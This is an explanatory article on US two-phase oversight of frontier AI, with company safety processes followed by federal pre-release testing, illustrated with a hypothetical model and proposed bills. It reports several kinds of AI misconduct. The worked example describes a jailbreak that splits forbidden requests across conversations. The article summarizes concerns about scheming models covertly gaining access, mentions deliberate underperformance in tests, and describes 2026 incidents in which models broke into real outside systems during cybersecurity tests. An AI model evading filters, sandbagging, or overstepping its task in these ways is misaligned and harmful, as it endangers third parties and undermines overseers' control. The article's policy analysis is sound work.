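# Company safety processes and federal testing of advanced AI products in the United States

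## The two-phase approach and its background

The two-phase approach is a way of overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) products in the United States. In the first phase, the company that develops a product runs an internal safety process in which it assesses the risks, tests the product, adds safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. In the second phase, a federal agency independent of the company tests the same product against safety thresholds, which are limits the government sets in advance. Commercial release, meaning any offer of the product to customers or the public, comes after both phases.

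The approach is mainly for the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, and products built on them. Its supporters worry most about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires the full sequence, though parts of it exist. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states that have passed laws on such frameworks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates some models for the federal government.

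### One model from start to finish

The names and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer called Corvane plans a model called C5, and Congress has passed a law that covers it. The steps might go like this.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0, before training | Corvane's safety team | Writes the first risk assessment. The team picks out cyberattack as the main danger and sets a capability threshold: if C5 can complete 20 of 100 practice break-ins unaided, Corvane must add stronger safeguards before release. |
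| Month 4 | Corvane's engineers | Test a half-trained copy, which completes 12 of 100. |
| Month 6 | Corvane's engineers | Test the finished model, which completes 31 of 100. C5 is over the threshold. |
| Month 7 | Corvane's engineers and red team (staff who attack the model on purpose) | The engineers add filters that block requests for help with an attack. The red team tries 300 times to get such help anyway and succeeds 3 times, or 1%. |
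| Month 8 | Corvane's executives | Read the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that C5 is safe enough to sell. They approve release and give the federal agency their test results and access to the model. |
| Month 9 | Federal testers | Make 1,000 attempts of their own. The legal limit is a 2% success rate. They succeed 46 times, or 4.6%, and C5 fails. |
| Month 10 | Corvane's engineers | Find that 38 of the 46 successes used one trick, splitting a forbidden request across several conversations. They rebuild the filters to catch it. |
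| Month 11 | Federal testers | Make 1,000 fresh attempts and succeed 11 times, or 1.1%. C5 passes, and Corvane puts it on sale. |

C5 could complete 31 of 100 practice computer break-ins in month 6 and still could in month 11. Corvane instead improved the safeguards that kept customers with bad intentions from using that ability, and the federal limit applied to those safeguards.

Corvane's 1% and the agency's 4.6% can both be honest results. The company's red team never thought of splitting requests. It also made too few attempts: with 3 successes in 300, the usual 95% confidence interval reaches nearly 3%, which is above the legal limit. (For 11 successes in 1,000 the interval stops just short of 2%, so C5 passed narrowly.)

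The federal phase delayed Corvane's sales of C5 by three months, but the company's own staff could have been using it since month 6. A federal test tied to commercial release does not cover this internal use unless Congress writes the law to include it.

Federal reviews already include some of these steps. Carvão writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI does red-teaming, gets access to companies' proprietary models and tries to get around their safety systems. CAISI has also said that its earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic turned up vulnerabilities, which the companies then patched. This is some evidence that outside testers find things insiders miss, but it comes from the tester and involves only companies that volunteered, so it is weak evidence about a company with something to hide.

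### The information problem

The information problem behind the two-phase approach is that the people best placed to judge a product's safety also profit from its release. Corvane, for example, knew more about C5 than anyone in government could, because it had the training data, the records of every internal test and the engineers who built the model. But it also stood to make money from the launch.

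Good information alone does not fix this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose launching a month early is worth $200 million to a developer, but the skipped testing leaves a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the country $50 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $500 million, so the country is better off if the company waits. But a company can lose only what it has. If bankruptcy caps its loss at $5 billion, its own expected cost is $50 million, so honest executives who know the exact risk could still choose to launch early.

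The government would also have trouble doing the whole job alone. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that outside audits need data and computing power that private companies mostly control. If only a developer's own employees can audit its system, enforcement is weak whatever the law requires.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe the same dilemma as two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Leaving the technical standards to industry creates a democratic deficit, because people who are not accountable to the public then make the choices about values that setting standards involves. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he writes from inside the industry.) They propose a market in regulatory services rather than a federal test, but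 their diagnosis fits either remedy.

In the two-phase approach, the developer produces the information because nobody else can do it as well. Someone who does not profit from the launch then checks it. This check is never fully independent, because federal testers rely on the developer for access to the model and for much of what they know about it.

Government testers also answer to political superiors. On August 1, 2025, President Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after the bureau published weak job figures. In *Firing a Chief Statistician*, Lemieux (2025) thinks it very unlikely that she rigged the figures, given how many of the bureau's nearly 2,000 employees work on the survey data, and expects her successor to have an incentive to avoid displeasing the president. AI testers could come under similar pressure to pass a favored company's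 model or hold up a rival's. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Publishing the thresholds in advance is partly a guard against such pressure, because the thresholds then bind the agency as well as the company, and outsiders can check the agency's decisions against them.

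### Private and public governance

The two phases follow an older distinction between private governance, the rules that firms, trade associations and other private bodies set for themselves, and public governance, which is binding law. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* (Hemphill and Longstreet, 2023) places the options for AI on a spectrum from an industry governed by market forces alone to one owned by the government. In between are several mixtures in which an industry regulates itself but outside groups or government officials take part, the government polices deceptive practices, or an autonomous agency can write rules.

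Hemphill and Longstreet, who teach management at the University of Michigan-Flint, call these mixtures meta-regulation. The term covers cases where an outside regulator deliberately pushes firms to build their own controls. Their example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a government-authorized nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. Membership fees and fines fund it, a board of 22 industry and public members runs it, and it can audit and punish firms. They also quote a critic, David Burton of the Heritage Foundation, who found that FINRA lacks the due process and transparency people expect of a regulator.

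They borrow a simple method for analyzing any regulatory scheme, which is to identify the target, the regulator, the command and the consequences of breaking it. A command can specify means (what the target must do) or ends (what it must achieve). In C5, the two phases use different kinds of command. Corvane's duties to assess risks and run a red team specify means. The 2% limit specifies an end, and the agency does not prescribe how Corvane meets it.

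Another difference is that Hemphill and Longstreet target particular applications of AI, such as hiring or credit approval, while the two-phase approach tests the model itself. Testing the model is harder because a general-purpose model has no single use to test it for.

They prefer to let private governance lead, mainly because of the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than legislatures can respond. A trade association can rewrite a code of conduct far sooner than Congress can amend a statute, and the code can apply across borders. They also argue that each industry knows best which practices work in its field, and that insurers, journalists and investors put pressure on firms that behave badly. They also cite a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, when it is easy to control, nobody knows enough about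 its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.

They acknowledge that private rules lack effective enforcement and that firms can use them to justify bad behavior faster than they could under formal regulation. They therefore want Congress to act, but lightly. It would endorse a core set of AI principles, bring standards-setting bodies into a national advisory committee, require that committee to report every year instead of every three years, and draw up an inventory of existing laws that already apply to AI. They also suggest that AI legislation could expire every three years unless Congress renews it. Their plan does not require any agency to test products before sale.

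Hemphill and Longstreet compared the published AI principles of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, a technology trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce. Safety and reliability was the only theme that all five shared. This is thin support for expecting much of companies on their own, and Hemphill and Longstreet acknowledge that their sample is not scientific. It is easy to agree on safety as a principle, but Google's version, "Be built and tested for safety", doesn't specify which test to use or what score is required, and a company and the public are likely to disagree on those points.

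The paper also dates from a time when AI was far weaker. Hemphill and Longstreet classed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as "narrow" AI, a tool for specific processes with well-defined rules. They thought software with human-like cognitive abilities was not yet feasible, and anything beyond it was decades away if it ever came. The harms they listed were mostly ones like job losses, privacy violations, deepfakes and biased algorithms. Three years later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain was "probably only a few short years away". He has an interest in the claim, but few people in 2026 would call the leading models narrow.

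Part of the 2023 argument still holds. Technical rules go out of date quickly, perhaps more quickly than before, which is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of statutes. The argument's reliance on correction after the fact is harder to defend. Lawsuits, product recalls and bad publicity can deal with a biased hiring tool, but they are of little use against the severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harm that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns about.

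Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend private governance in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing for voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups write together in an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach for when practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* argues that private governance can work for most technologies but that AI is an exception. The two-phase approach falls between these positions because it keeps the company's own process but does not rely on it alone.

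### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

The federal government began by requiring developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models itself. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised to share models for government testing before and after release. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* questioned how much the companies would actually share and whether the agency had the skill to evaluate what it got, and both doubts still apply. A similar British arrangement from 2023 had produced mixed results.

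President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. Hemphill (2025), in *Biden, Trump, and AI*, describes the new policy as a lighter approach that put national security and commercial advantage first. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. Private companies took on much of the governance themselves. In March 2025, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva wrote that the private sector was setting the agenda and drafting its own guidelines.

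Members of Congress proposed laws on frontier models in these years, but none passed. On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues (a Republican, two Democrats and an independent) introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Office would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations.

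The procedure would have gone as follows:

1. The Office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It may not require tests for anything else.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results.
3. The Office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. It grades the results against a standard rubric and judges whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient.
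4. If they are not, the Office may prohibit deployment. The developer can ask for a new review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and either takes up to another 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Breaking other rules would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would have authorized $50 million to pay for all this.

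The Romney bill has the outline of the two-phase approach, but the developer runs the government's test, which is a large difference from the story of C5. Under the bill, federal staff would have been grading Corvane's own 3-in-300 result. They might never have learned of the splitting trick unless they asked for more material or the Office had already built it into its evaluation.

The bill would also have required the Office to establish a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a threat without access to any such model. The evaluation would have measured any increase over that baseline, so a model that repeated dangerous but widely available facts could have passed. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it.

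Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would make testing mandatory at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Developers would have to give the department detailed information about their frontier models before deployment, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of Hawley's AI bills. The proposal has not become law.

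Congress was less opposed to AI rules than its lack of legislation suggests. When Republicans added a provision to the 2025 budget bill that would have withheld some federal money from states that regulated AI, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Even so, Hemphill judged that fall that strong federal intervention was unlikely under Trump, though he added that the politics were fluid. Jordamøn (2026) reported in *LLMs on Lockdown* that in May 2026 the administration moved toward mandatory evaluation of frontier models. Trump also issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI that year.

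### Proposals with the same shape

The two-phase approach has no single author, and no standard text appears to set it out under that name. Hemphill did not propose it. He ends his 2025 article by asking, without answering, whether companies' own practices will be enough to avoid a calamity or a public backlash.

People with quite different interests have proposed the two-phase approach. It appears in Romney's bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the bills of 2026, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for turning the rules that states have developed into a national framework. OpenAI is an unexpected supporter because it would itself have to submit to the tests, so the details of its version deserve a close look.

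According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release from roughly five leading companies. C5's failure in month 9 could have kept it off the market under Romney's bill, but under OpenAI's blueprint Corvane could have started selling it despite the result.

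## Deciding which products are covered and when testing starts

A law that follows the two-phase approach has to define which products it covers and when the federal phase begins. Lawmakers can define coverage by the computing power used to build a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the abilities the model shows in tests, or the use its seller intends. American laws and bills mostly rely on the first two, which a company can check in its own records without testing the model.

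### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual legal threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which appears in both California's SB 53 and the Romney bill. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of that threshold.

Belfield accepts that regulating models by ability would be more direct than regulating them by training compute. But governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer knows its compute budget before training begins. Very few companies can afford a training run above the compute threshold, so the rule exempts nearly all developers.

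Compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. Suppose C5 took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for the same abilities every year. After two years a rival could match C5 with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half the legal threshold, so federal testers would not see its model. Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for governing AI through compute.

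Over time, the threshold also starts to cover models that don't need testing. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 2,000 times the threshold. By then a model trained with just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations might be quite ordinary, and testing it could waste the agency's time. Belfield says regulators intend to raise the threshold so that it affects only a few systems, but raising it exempts more of the capable models that are cheap to train.

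Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the aim as covering the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If small models become dangerous, the Under Secretary would need a new act of Congress to cover their developers.

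The bill counts the compute from a model's original training and from any later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. A distilled copy of C5 could therefore have many of C5's abilities but a tiny official compute figure.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California uses the same threshold for its heavier duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so being covered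 by one of these laws does not mean that the government tests a product before release.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. It measures revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months and counts affiliated companies together.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
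| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

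A developer has to meet both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money on AI and earned $40 million would not even be a large frontier developer under this bill, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could easily be in this position, because it would have little to sell.

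A test based on revenue alone has a different flaw. It could put a big retailer that trains one modest model over the compute threshold under the same duties as a leading AI company. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem, but a developer efficient enough to build a dangerous model for $800 million stays in the lightest tier.

Trahan published a revised bill in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the new version added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. The term means AI that can train a more powerful successor without human help.

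### Measured capability and intended use

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of what the model cost. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Federal agencies would set the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards.

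This would cover the efficient rival that the compute threshold misses. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Testing can also underestimate a model's abilities if the testers don't know how to bring them out, or if the model performs worse on purpose.

An inexpensive first screen could avoid this circularity. For example, a law could require every developer of a general-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations to run 100 standard practice break-ins, and send any model that completes 20 or more to the federal phase. The compute threshold would determine only which developers must run the screen, so it could be set low without burdening many companies. The screen would still need spot checks because developers would be grading their own models.

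Intended use is the weakest criterion for deciding which general-purpose models are covered. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth by Verma, Salha and colleagues, sorts AI systems into three tiers. Consumer chatbots and writing assistants are in the lightest tier, which mainly requires disclosure and recordkeeping. Hiring and credit-scoring tools need bias testing and an annual audit. Systems for medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons go to a review board before deployment.

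These tiers make sense for the harms they target, such as a wrongful arrest or a loan refused because of race. But Corvane could sell C5 as a consumer chatbot, which would put it in the lightest tier even though it can break into computers. A small program that reads eye scans would go to the board, even though it could not help anyone carry out an attack. Use-based rules are better suited to sellers of finished products, alongside a separate test of the underlying model.

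### Products built on someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products pay for access to a frontier model and build software around it, rather than training their own. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, concludes that the draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI models in their daily operations.

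This makes sense for a company that uses C5 to answer customers' emails, but less sense for one that gives C5 new abilities. Suppose a security firm connects C5 to a library of hacking tools and a program that lets it retry failed attacks, and the combination completes 45 of 100 practice break-ins instead of 31. The compute figure is the same because nobody has trained C5 further. The federal agency tested C5 without the tools, and the security firm never developed a frontier model. A law could close this gap by requiring Corvane to test C5 with the strongest tools its customers are likely to attach, which is also cheaper than testing thousands of customers' products.

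Fine-tuning can produce the opposite mistake. If a startup downloads a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it to legal work, the adapted model is above the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, because the Act adds the original training to the later fine-tuning. The definition of a frontier developer could be read to include the startup, which would then have to publish its own reports and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It could also be read to cover only companies that did the large computation themselves. Congress could settle this with one sentence, for example by exempting anyone who adds less than 1% to the original compute, unless the new training removes safeguards or targets a dangerous ability.

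### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight. Users can copy it, change it and keep it on their own computers, so neither the developer nor the government can recall it.

A release test designed for C5 would not work for an open-weight model. C5 passed because of its filters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight version can run it without them. Such a model should therefore be tested for what it can do without safeguards, including after someone has fine-tuned it to be more dangerous. C5 would have failed that test in month 11 as well.

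The timing of tests also matters more for open-weight models. If federal testers had found the splitting trick a month after C5 went on sale, Corvane could have changed its filters for every customer that day. If Corvane had published the model's weights, the discovery would have come too late. New tools can also make an open-weight model more capable years after it passes testing, so the limit should leave a margin for improvement.

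The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report. This is better than treating the open-weight version as the same product. But the developer may publish the report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for anyone to act on it.

Universities and small companies rely on open-weight models, and testing these models this strictly would keep some useful ones off the market. It would also do little about weights that a foreign developer has already put online. A strict rule is easiest to defend for the few models whose abilities without safeguards exceed those of models people can already download.

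### When an update becomes a new product

Developers change their models after release, so the law has to define how much change requires another test. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, a new way to fine-tune the model and the release of the model's weights. This definition is nearly circular, because a developer may not know whether a change requires an assessment until after doing one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

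Suppose Corvane updates C5 five times in its first year on sale. The figures are invented.

| Update | What changes | Practice break-ins completed (of 100) | Attempts that get past the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | | 31 | 1.1% |
| 1 | Runs faster | 31 | 1.1% |
| 2 | More training on computer code | 36 | 1.1% |
| 3 | Can browse the web and run programs | 44 | 1.2% |
| 4 | More training on long tasks | 49 | 1.2% |
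| 5 | Looser filters, after complaints about refusals | 49 | 3.0% |

If the law requires a new test only when the score rises by 10 or more from one version to the next, Corvane never has to have its model retested, because the largest single step is 8, even though the model gains 18 over the year. Comparing each version with the last one the agency tested works better. Update 3 then triggers a new test because it scores 13 above the tested version.

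Neither rule covers update 5, which adds no ability but takes the product over the 2% legal limit. The law needs a second trigger for any change that weakens safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's wording would clearly cover update 3, which adds a feature, and would probably cover update 5. It is less clear whether the wording covers updates 2 and 4, because they change the model itself rather than how Corvane deploys it.

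Testing every update would avoid these arguments but delay releases. If each test took a month, Corvane would spend five months of the year waiting, and customers would have to wait even for the harmless speed improvement. A quick automated rerun of the agency's earlier attacks could cover small updates. Repairs that only strengthen the filters should be released immediately and tested afterwards, since delay would leave customers with the weaker version.

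### Commercial release or earlier

The hardest choice is when the federal phase starts. The bills give different answers:

- The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. It does cover internal use in other ways, through the risk summaries and the IVO's assessments.
- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testing before a model reaches the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.
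- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills. The act would even let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, which would extend regulation to the research stage.

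Belfield describes a still earlier starting point. At first, developers would notify the government of large training runs. Later, they might have to submit a risk assessment or get approval before starting one, as is already required for some high-risk biology experiments and rocket launches. This is the only option that could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it also gives the government the least evidence to judge, because the model does not exist yet.

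#### The case for covering internal deployment

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues make the main argument against waiting until release to test AI systems. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it.

They argue that the most advanced systems always exist inside a company first, and that the most valuable use of these systems there is AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that automates this work can build a better system sooner, which widens its lead. It may then prefer to keep its best model secret and sell less of it. A test tied to commercial release would happen late or never for such a model.

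They particularly worry that a company could unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to build or check its successors. The system could gain access to more of the company's computers without anyone noticing. They also worry that a small group could gain so much economic or political power through its private AI that it could weaken democratic institutions before the public knows the AI exists.

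Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use models internally, and that no public evidence shows whether these models get less scrutiny. Some later evidence supports the first part of their argument. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The prediction that companies will hold back their best models is harder to assess, and OpenAI still put GPT-6 Astra on the market in September 2026.

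They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. A company facing a million-dollar daily fine would surely contest the broader reading of an older text, so Congress would do better to define the term explicitly.

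The paper's recommendations are for companies and don't go as far as a federal test would. It recommends that developers test for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use the most advanced systems, set up two internal oversight bodies, share key safety information with the government and plan jointly for disasters.

A federal test before internal deployment would also have to be different. The 2% limit would have been irrelevant, because C5 had no filters in month 6 and the filters were not meant for Corvane's employees. Testers would instead need to check whether C5 stays within its permissions, whether staff can see what it is doing and stop it, and whether a thief could steal its weights.

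#### The 2026 break-ins during testing

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the incidents to a configuration error. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test systems were connected to the internet.

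Anthropic blamed the configuration in part, but it also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment is critical of the models, but it comes from the company that made them.

Meta and Google confirmed similar events (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others that took over a German website in May. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks without disclosing it.

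Jacobs used such incidents to argue for the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". But it isn't obvious that any of the proposed triggers would have prevented the break-ins.

A test before commercial release would not have prevented these models from escaping, because developers must run their own dangerous tests before then. A test before internal deployment has nearly the same gap. If the law treats the developer's first experiments as deployment, nobody can gather the evidence the agency needs. If the law exempts those experiments, it exempts the situation in which these models escaped. For a model that staff were already using, an earlier federal test might have revealed the recklessness, but only if the testers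 had checked whether the model stops when a supposedly simulated target looks real.

Belfield's assessment before training comes closest, since it would include the developer's plans for testing. A regulator could have asked how Anthropic would keep its test systems off the internet. But even with a good plan, an engineer can configure a network wrongly. It would probably be more effective to require developers to isolate their test systems from the first test of dangerous abilities and have someone outside the team verify the isolation. Federal testers should follow the same rule because they will be running the same kind of attacks.

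The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report incidents within 72 hours would also have applied without any release, because it covers "loss of control" of a model, including in internal use. Companies could dispute whether a model is out of control when it attacks the wrong computer during an assigned attack, so the law should explicitly list unauthorized access to outside systems as a reportable incident.

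#### Research and secrecy

Critics argue that starting testing earlier burdens research and exposes secrets. Verma and colleagues would require certification for deployment but not for development, so that companies and universities can experiment without permission and the United States does not fall behind competitors. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft. He said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that they "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records".

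Belfield argues that sharing risk assessments would add little burden because frontier training runs are rare, expensive and carefully planned, and companies already need the assessments. This is true of training runs but not of internal versions. Suppose Corvane makes 40 versions of C5 in a year and each federal test takes a team one month. The agency would need at least four teams for Corvane alone, and researchers would constantly be waiting. If the law instead covered only versions that can change company code or run experiments without a person approving each step, there might be three to test each year.

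The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than one already on sale, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises, and it limits federal access to staff who need the information. But it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports on internal risks, which could put sensitive documents in dozens of offices.

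These costs justify keeping the early trigger narrow, but not waiting until release to start testing. For C5, the federal phase could begin in month 6 with a short test on Corvane's premises, before the company lets the model work unsupervised on its code. The longer test of the filters could stay in month 9, when the filters would be available.

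## Running the developer's internal safety process

A developer's internal safety process has seven steps. The company's staff identify the dangers, test for them, add safeguards and write a safety case. People outside the product team then review the case, someone decides whether to go ahead, and the company records the decision. OpenAI has published rules on most of these steps in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union.

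### Naming the dangers

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and the company must be able to measure the ability that would make it possible. Three dangers met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

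Measurability is a questionable criterion, because a danger can be serious before anyone has a good test for it. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of dangers for research, including models that act alone for long periods and models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The company's two frameworks also define severe harm differently. In the 2025 framework, it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the 2026 framework, it means any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would count only under the 2026 definition.

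A fixed list of risks misses dangers that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Corvane's first risk assessment identified cyberattack as the main danger. If C5 had also become unusually good at designing toxins, a hundred practice break-ins would not have revealed it, but a few weeks of testing by outside experts with no list to follow might have.

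### Testing for them

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model above the "High" threshold makes an existing kind of harm much easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model above the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

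Every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has a set score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals, and they give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

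Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score close to the maximum. If one version of C5 completed 98 of 100 practice break-ins and the next completed 99, Corvane would learn almost nothing about how much more dangerous the new version was.

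### Adding safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, staff list the ways a harm could happen once the model is released. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a score it has to reach. They do this separately for malicious customers and for a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own by pursuing something its developers did not intend. Safeguards against malicious customers include filters that block dangerous requests, and those against a misaligned model include limits on which files and networks it can reach.

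The best mix of safeguards changes as a model nears public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm on its own.

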